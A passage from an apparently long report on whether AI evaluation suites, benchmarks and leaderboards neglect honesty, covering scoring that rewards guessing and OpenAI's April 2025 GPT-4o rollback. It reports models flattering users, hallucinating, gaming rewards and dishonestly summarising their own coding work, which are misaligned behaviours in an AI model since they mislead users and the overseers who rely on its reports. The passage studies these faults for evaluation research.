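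Almost none of this evidence comes from outcome-based programmes. No Child Left Behind tested every child at fixed ages, while Spady wanted to fix the standard and let students take different amounts of time to reach it. The British doctors' scheme had "outcomes" in its name, but only 10 of its 76 clinical indicators measured results for patients, such as controlled blood pressure. Most of the others paid for procedures. The Indian trial rewarded progress on ordinary tests, and Vermont's portfolios did not decide who could graduate.

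These studies can show how people respond to rewards, which is the part of the critics' argument that Tam and Bagnall left most open, but not whether a school that stated its outcomes and let pupils try again would have neglected creativity. Testing that would have required measuring creativity or responsibility before and after the change, both in such schools and in similar schools that didn't make it. Pennsylvania had once been unusually well placed to do this because it had school-level scores for attitudes from the early 1970s. But it had stopped measuring tolerance more than a decade before it proposed to make respect for others a condition of graduation.

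## Have AI evaluation suites become narrower or broader?

Schools seldom recorded what they had stopped teaching, which made displacement hard to document. AI developers publish many of their test results when they release a model, so anyone can at least count the gaps in what they report. The benchmarks that researchers publish and the full suites that the largest developers run have mostly grown broader since about 2023, and the developers' suites now include tests of honesty and sycophancy. Over roughly the same period, developers disclosed less about their models' effects on society. The scores at the top of launch pages and the indexes that rank models still deal mainly with ability.

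### Effects on society

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count of what developers leave out. It covers what developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and September 2025, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored coverage of seven topics from 0 to 3. On bias, for example, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for only a statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to understand the test.

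The table shows how many of the 186 reports scored 0 on each topic, followed by the average score for each year. The yearly averages combine the paper's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models.

| Topic | Reports scoring 0 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
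| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the average score fell for every topic except privacy, which was close to zero throughout. Part of the decline may reflect a change in who was releasing models, since the 2022 figures cover only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive releases by the same developers. Meta, for example, gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. The scores for bias and sensitive content recovered to above 1 in the third quarter of 2025, though that quarter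 had only eleven models. The score for energy and emissions stayed at 0.2.

Outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, against 0.77 for developers' own. The gap is partly due to how the researchers collected their sources. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study that didn't cover bias wasn't scored on it, while every developer's release report was scored on all seven topics. The comparison does show that outsiders filled some gaps, especially on sensitive content. But the researchers found no outside evaluations of the working conditions of labellers and moderators, because outsiders can't study these without information from the developer.

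Difficulty of measurement does not seem to be the only reason goals disappear. Energy use and cost should be among the best-reported topics, because a developer knows which chips it used and for how long, and it has the bills. Yet more than half of the reports had nothing on either, even though a report earned a point for naming the hardware from which a reader might estimate the rest. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on energy and emissions across its models, while Anthropic averaged 0 across nine releases. Energy figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and for Mistral Large came out roughly six to eighteen months after the models did, so it was possible to produce them.

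Universities and non-profit organisations gave more detail on energy and emissions than companies did, and developers who let anyone download their models tended to give more than those who didn't. This is probably because they had less to lose by disclosing it, since a university is unlikely to find electricity easier to measure than Google does.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025. One, who worked at a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person added that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

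Other interviewees blamed the difficulty of measurement. One described most of the topics as "fairly nebulous and hard to measure", and another said that designing new tests took an enormous amount of time. Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees attributed both to its being easier to define and to the embarrassment failures cause a company. We therefore can't use this topic to tell the two explanations apart. Ten interviews are also too few to show how common each motive is.

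Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps come from difficulty and others from a choice of priorities. They put privacy and working conditions in the first group because reliable methods are lacking. This is convincing for privacy, since a tester has to find out whether a model has memorised personal information from anywhere in its training data, but less convincing for working conditions. Although stress among moderators is hard to measure, a company can count the people it pays and look up their pay.

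Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, had described reporting on these topics as fragmented in 2024. Reuel also co-wrote the Index, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The seven topics do not include honesty, sycophancy or judgement. The researchers also left out evaluations that developers had run jointly with outside safety bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, because these covered other subjects, including biological weapons. Their study therefore documents a decline in reporting on the seven topics, but other evidence is needed to establish what happened to reporting on the rest.

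### Published benchmarks

Researchers used to worry that their field relied on too few benchmarks. In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues found that people working on a given type of task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, reports that Koch's team also found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. In 2022 a Stanford group published HELM, which scored language models on accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, toxicity and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

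The number of safety benchmarks then grew quickly. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey by Paul Röttger and others in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023. Researchers released another 15 datasets in the first two months of 2024. But more tests don't necessarily cover more qualities. Eriksson and colleagues also cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability, much as BBQ scores track reasoning.

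More recently, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into 18 categories. Many of these concern knowledge or reasoning, such as mathematics, law, finance and the natural sciences. Others cover software engineering, images and video, and work by AI agents. There is no category for honesty, sycophancy or character. The closest to honesty and good judgement are "safety", "hallucination" and "robustness".

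This does not show that nobody has published such tests. The researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, categorize each benchmark from its name alone, then corrected its choices by hand. For example, it had put JudgeBench, a test of AI models as graders, under law. They told the model to reserve "safety" for tests of harm avoidance, toxicity and resistance to attack, and to put alignment tests under "applied reasoning" or "general", so a test of sycophancy could be in the catalogue under "general". But a reader who uses the categories to look for gaps won't notice if there are few tests of honesty, because the catalogue has no category for them.

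The catalogue lists EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, under commonsense reasoning, with a note that the choice was doubtful. In 2025 a journalist suggested to Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI systems that support patients, that people regard abilities as less important if standard benchmarks can't assess them. The journalist's example was the improved emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's model GPT-4.5. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter called dismissing emotional sensitivity for this reason completely inappropriate, because he had repeatedly seen models write things that would upset patients, and people had told him that GPT-4.5 did better.

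This is thin evidence that anyone dismissed the skill. Reiter suspected that the journalist was exaggerating to provoke him, and OpenAI had advertised the model's emotional intelligence at launch. Reiter's own experience is more informative, because he had tried and failed to get support for building benchmarks of emotionally appropriate writing. He described a circle in which a skill seems unimportant because it has no benchmark, so nobody pays to build one. A test of emotional intelligence, EQ-Bench, had existed since 2023, but it wasn't designed for texts that patients read.

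In another paper called *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, nearly all published by 2023, and sorted them by the principle each was meant to assess. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. Seven other principles, including dignity and responsibility, shared about 10%. Responsibility here is more about who answers for an AI system than about anyone's character.

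Difficulty explains some of this imbalance. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy dealt with how people interact with a system's output, which usually means recruiting participants. Only a quarter of all the measures did so, and most of the others assessed the model or its output alone, which is cheaper. But 81 of the 84 measures of trust also dealt with people's interactions, and trust still had more measures than the seven neglected principles combined. Researchers were evidently willing to do the harder kind of study when they cared about the result. Trust may have received this attention partly because companies have an obvious interest in whether people trust their products.

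### Developers' full suites

A system card shows only the tests that a developer chooses to publish, but it is the best available guide to the full suite. For most models, it is a poor guide. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards, shorter documents of the same kind, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often in only a sentence or two. About 20% mentioned interpretability, the study of how a model works inside.

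Mamirov and colleagues also built a checklist and used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models against it. Tests for deception were worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the possible 200. They lost 124 of a possible 200 for hallucination, meaning invented facts, and 116 for child safety. This ranking depends partly on the weights. Sycophancy was worth only 2 points per model, so it could not have ranked first. Even so, the typical developer in this sample had published little or nothing about whether its model deceives people.

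The largest developers are different. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 included tests for deception and sycophancy, as well as attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 included investigations of reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring rule, and an assessment of the model's welfare.

How broad a suite looks also depends on the checklist used to judge it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0 on all seven social topics in Reuel and colleagues' study, yet Mamirov and colleagues ranked it among the best-documented developers, at about 80%. The two studies covered different periods, but their results probably differ mainly because they assessed different things. The model card for xAI's Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which count for much more on Mamirov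 and colleagues' checklist.

Some honesty tests predate the recent growth in system cards. Anthropic's March 2024 card for Claude 3 gave results on 100Q-Hard, a set of obscure questions on which a model could admit that it didn't know the answer. In May 2025, with Claude 4, the company added a broad alignment assessment to check for deception and other unwanted behavior.

OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its release process after a public failure. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users, and it admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on releases had tracked sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card included such a test that August. Sycophancy was no easier to score in August than in April, so difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. The public failure had given OpenAI a much stronger reason to test for it.

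By 2026 the list had become much longer. The card that Anthropic (2026) published for Claude Mythos Preview in April contained several tests that bear on honesty, summarised by hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. They covered:

- factual questions, including 100Q-Hard;
- questions with false premises, which a model ought to challenge;
- MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie;
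- requests that depend on a tool or document the model doesn't have.

Anthropic also scored the model on fifteen dimensions, including honesty, drawn from the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A separate automated audit tracked sycophancy, evasiveness and needless refusals.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported large improvements in hallucination and sycophancy over the previous Sonnet model. It also tracked what it called "wet blanket" responses, apparently the opposite fault from flattery. Tracking both helps construct validity, because a company that measured only sycophancy could improve its score by making the model disagreeable and might not notice.

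OpenAI's suite has grown in a similar direction. The alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. OpenAI also looked for cases in which the model reasoned about how somebody would grade or reward it. Six days after publication, the company revised the section to make clear which tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a test built before or during training may have influenced the training. OpenAI also added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

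This evidence counts against the simplest version of the critics' prediction, that hard-to-score goals would be left out. Anthropic and OpenAI have added many tests of honesty while also expanding their tests of coding and science. Anthropic is an especially clear example of how priorities shape what gets tested. It has built tests for evasiveness and for honesty under pressure, which are hard to score, yet the nine releases in Reuel and colleagues' study contained nothing on energy use, which is much easier to score.

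The growth is limited evidence because system cards have become so long that nearly everything in them has grown. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. A count of tests also doesn't measure how much they influence a decision to release a model, or how much staff time goes into improving the results. A company could add ten pages on honesty and still do most of its work on coding. The tests are also hard to count because section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they examined, with information about how to use a model under 97 different headings. A search for the word "honesty" would therefore miss some tests of it and find some passages that aren't tests.

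Outsiders can rarely check the results. In the catalogue behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one kind of source, usually either an outsider or the developer. For 180 pairs that both had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders gave about 17% of them. These figures cover benchmarks in general, and tests of honesty may be better or worse. But they do mean that readers usually have to take a new honesty test in a system card on trust.

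### The scores at the top of a launch page

Far more people see a launch page than read a system card. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling the model the smartest and best aligned in the world. The first scores on the page, which support only the claim about intelligence, are 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles), and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test).

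Customers can find the safety evidence on a separate page, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports, for example, that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a similar pattern. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed knowledge work, tool use, cybersecurity, spatial reasoning and scientific research among the model's strengths. Digital Applied, a consultancy, complained that most coverage stopped at the headline table of benchmarks. It pointed to a test on page 155 of the system card that measured how often the model summarized its own coding work dishonestly. The rate was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Digital Applied sells advice on AI, so it has an incentive to say that others missed something, but a change of that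 size would matter to anyone who lets a model write code unsupervised.

Google's table of test results for the launch of Gemini 3 in November 2025 had about twenty rows and, unusually, included two tests of factual accuracy. Google's announcement also said the model flattered users less, but the table had no row for sycophancy.

| Model | Examples of what the system card covers | What the launch led with |
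|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Honeypots; reasoning about grades and rewards; whether good conduct carries over to new situations | Mathematics, interactive puzzles, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Dangerous capabilities; hidden instructions in text the model reads; sabotage; honesty about its own code | Knowledge work, tool use, cybersecurity, spatial reasoning, scientific research |
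| Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Training data; sustainability; safety; severe risks | Reasoning, mathematics, coding, images and video, factual accuracy |

A launch page is an advertisement, so readers don't expect it to be complete. Its table of scores matters because rival companies use it to compare themselves. Campbell expected a measure to do the most damage when money and power depended on it, and this describes the headline scores much better than the results on page 155 of a system card. If developers move effort from honesty to ability, they are most likely to do it to raise these scores. This is a reason to expect displacement, but the tables can't show whether any has happened.

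Some developers may leave honesty out of the headlines because they have no improvement to advertise. On the test of honesty under pressure, hugobowne gives Claude Mythos Preview 95.4%, the same score as the best earlier Claude models. But a lack of improvement can't explain why the fall in dishonest code summaries got so little attention.

The same cybersecurity test can be used to warn of misuse and to sell a model. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the models had its strongest cybersecurity abilities so far, based on tests that included ExploitBench, and it treated the result as a warning about possible misuse. OpenAI's launch page presents a perfect score on the same benchmark as a selling point. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore have support from both people who worry about the models and people who sell them. A test of sycophancy has less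 commercial appeal, since a poor score is bad publicity and a good one may not attract many buyers.

### Composite indexes

An index reduces several benchmarks to one number, so whoever designs it has to decide what to leave out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index of ten evaluations, and ranks models separately on price and speed. The version that it introduced in January 2026 contained:

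- GDPval-AA, which sets professional tasks such as writing reports;
- τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates customer service;
- Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, which test programming;
- AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents;
- IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions;
- Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt, which consist of hard academic questions, many of them in science;
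- AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and takes away points for wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience was new to the index that month. It deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, so a model scores better by admitting ignorance than by guessing wrong. Artificial Analysis had removed three older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding to make room for it and two others. The index became slightly broader because it began to reward admitting ignorance, which the critics would have expected it to neglect. This is also the easiest part of honesty to score, because a program can check whether an answer is right, wrong or missing. The index has no test of whether a model flatters its user or hides a mistake.

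Stanford's HELM went from one broad set of scores to several specialised ones. The 2022 version reported accuracy alongside fairness, toxicity and calibration. In 2025 the Stanford group launched HELM Capabilities, which covers only ability, and the group has a separate leaderboard for safety. Reiter liked the suite's stated aim of covering diverse abilities but was disappointed that it included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which he thought measured much the same thing, and no tests of applied work such as software development. Separate leaderboards can be clearer than a crowded one, but they also let a reader look up ability without seeing safety scores.

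For its Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI instead collects results for hundreds of models on many benchmarks, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, and fits a statistical model to them. The statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a high score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The index can then compare two AI models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

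This works best when scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together, and honesty scores might not follow the rest. Suppose a weak model readily declines questions it can't answer, while a much stronger one makes up answers. An honesty test would then rank them in the opposite order from the mathematics tests, and a scale that measures only one kind of ability can't represent that. Adding the test would make the index a worse measure of ability without making it a good measure of honesty. Epoch therefore has a sound technical reason to leave honesty out, whether or not anyone wants it measured.

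Problems arise if people treat the index as a measure of how good a model is overall. Developers do pay attention to it. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic refers to an internal version of Epoch's index, which it had to rename to avoid confusion with the public one. A company that tracked only this number would get no warning if its models became less honest as they became more capable. Anthropic's other tests could provide that warning if they measure what they are supposed to.

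## Do scores for accuracy and user approval make AI systems less honest?

A developer can run dozens of honesty tests and still train and select its models by scores that favour dishonesty. On most benchmarks, a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users partly because the company had used their approval as a reward in training.

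### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student in that exam should never leave a blank. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a test scores only accuracy, giving that answer earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining (saying "I don't know") earns 0. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, such as a random birthday, scores higher on average than abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

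They propose making wrong answers cost points, as the American SAT once did, and telling the model the rule. An evaluator picks a confidence threshold t, and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2), so the guess at 30% is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

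| Chance of being right | Plain accuracy | Wrong answer costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as invented facts. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with invented facts.

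The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen because people pay attention to them. The researchers acknowledge that HELM, the Stanford collection, includes tests on which "I don't know" can be correct, but they argue that such tests have too little influence. Suppose a developer averages ten benchmarks, and a model that guesses more gains 3 points on nine and loses 20 on the one that penalises errors. Its average still rises by 0.7 points. The researchers therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests of hallucination.

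A grader can recognise "I don't know" more easily than it can check a proof, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't excuse this omission. Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is harder, because a wrong acronym does much less damage than a wrong load limit for a lift, and people will disagree about how much less. Opponents of outcome-based education in Pennsylvania had asked a similar question about who would set the standard for self-esteem. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary and want evaluators to state it openly, so that the model's developer at least can't call the marking unfair.

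Hallucination begins before any benchmark matters, when a developer trains the model to predict text. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training removes many such errors, and the argument about scores is meant to explain why some remain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

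A guess isn't always dishonest. A student who guesses in an exam deceives nobody, because the examiner knows that students may guess. But a model that guesses in the same way when a patient asks about a drug can cause harm, because the patient may take a confident answer as a sign of knowledge.

### What accuracy hides

A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, has better evidence that accuracy scores can favour the wrong model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, once with no instructions about guessing and once with instructions to guess if unsure.

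| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would put o4-mini first in the ordinary setting, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini did slightly better once both were guessing, so o4-mini's lead didn't come from knowing more. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions in the ordinary setting and o4-mini about −56. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that pressure for accuracy caused o4-mini to guess.

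The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The check reduced wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A company that chose between versions by accuracy would reject the one with the check. When a wrong answer lost one point and the question said so, all four models scored higher with the check, and GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

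Most of this improvement came from the penalty itself, since all four models also did better with the check when a wrong answer lost a point and the models weren't told. The advantage of stating the rule is that one model can be tested at several penalties and should adapt to each. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below a program that always says "I don't know".

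### Models that abstain without weighing the odds

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model an incentive to abstain, but the model still has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule, which rewards answering only above a chosen level of confidence.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller open models follow a stated threshold for when to answer. The main experiment used twelve versions of four models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models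 abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, which shows that they were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to the threshold.

To check whether the models' problem was not knowing their chances of being right, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, along with the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. This is evidence against the hope that a line in the prompt will fix hallucination, but the models were small, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes.

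Moon's result also shows why a test of honesty shouldn't count only abstentions. An evaluator who did that would conclude that the extra line had made the models far more honest about their ignorance, when many had just stopped answering. Training can cause the same problem, and Moon cites work in which a model rewarded for abstaining ended up abstaining every time.

### Did anyone change the scoring?

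*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four benchmarks it calls dominant (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still give no credit for abstaining. It adds that developers who train a model on GSM8K's answers typically give zero for anything that doesn't match the stored number, so the scoring directly teaches the model that "I don't know" is as bad as a mistake. But those four benchmarks are now old, and none of them is in the current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

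AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes this rate as a share of all answers, which can't be right, since it gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, and these add up to more than 100%.

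With these definitions, anyone can calculate from the published scores how often a model was wrong. The table does this for leading models, using rounded figures. The first three rows come from earlier 2026 editions of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The last two come from the October 2026 edition, which dropped questions that had become too easy, and its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

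| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Google's models changed most clearly. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by almost half, while accuracy fell by one point. If the newer model mainly stopped guessing where the older one had guessed, those guesses had hardly ever been right. Accuracy and candour therefore conflicted only slightly in these models.

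OpenAI was slower to change, although its own researchers had diagnosed the problem. GPT-5.5, released after their paper, had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard at the time but answered more than a third of the questions wrongly. GPT-6 Astra later reached a net score of 44 on the same version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis. Its accuracy was no higher than about 65%, so it can't have answered much more than a fifth of the questions wrongly. We can't tell from these figures why a company changed course. It may have wanted more candid models, or a better place on a leaderboard that had begun to count errors.

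The Intelligence Index gives developers some reason to care about hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate makes up 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it skips. Out of every 100 questions, a model with Claude Fable 5.1's scores answers 22 wrongly and skips 10. If it answered one of those 10 correctly, its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, which would subtract 0.11. If it answered that question wrongly, it would lose 0.16 points. The index therefore strongly discourages this model from guessing, but it also doesn't reward the model for learning the answer to a question it would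 otherwise have skipped.

Most of the index has no such protection. The revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which makes up 10% of the index, still counts only correct answers. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document with even one material hallucination, but it leaves this test out of the index. The main scores have therefore moved only part of the way towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

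### The GPT-4o update

User approval depends less on facts than accuracy does, because it reflects what users like, and people often like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people judging its answers instead of giving better ones.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that users shared screenshots of fawning replies. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

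OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared a few days later and is much more detailed.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each answer with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

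An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. A user presents a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Changing the weights can therefore make training favour flattery, even if nobody intends that and the primary signal still scores candour just as highly.

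Nearly all the numbers OpenAI checked before the release looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. But OpenAI could hardly have relied on this trial to reveal problems with a model trained to win approval, because the trial also measured approval.

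Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them warned that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, although colleagues had been discussing that risk for some time, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the trial users had liked it.

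Dunne's detached observer helps to explain this choice. Anybody could check the ratings, but the testers' unease depended on long familiarity with the model and a sense of how it ought to behave. OpenAI had paid for their judgement but gave it less weight because it wasn't expressed as a number. This was easier to do because no release test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles already discouraged it and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release.

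Besides adding sycophancy tests, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. The commitment to act on judgement alone is more important than the new tests, because a sycophancy test would not catch the next unscored fault. It is also harder for outsiders to verify, since companies rarely announce the releases they decided against.

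Newer tests include the one used for Anthropic's sycophancy results for Claude Sonnet 5. Artificial Analysis now has a benchmark in which judges rate 30 personality traits to measure how a model communicates rather than whether it is correct. That benchmark doesn't count towards the Intelligence Index, so flattering users less doesn't raise a model's score on the index.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible, but it was an early assessment of the company's own mistake, and OpenAI published no data that others could use to test it. The company also said that several changes had contributed, including one to the model's memory of past conversations. The evidence on the decision to release is better, because OpenAI admitted something that reflected badly on it, that it had overridden a warning because of favourable scores.

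### Are better models more honest anyway?

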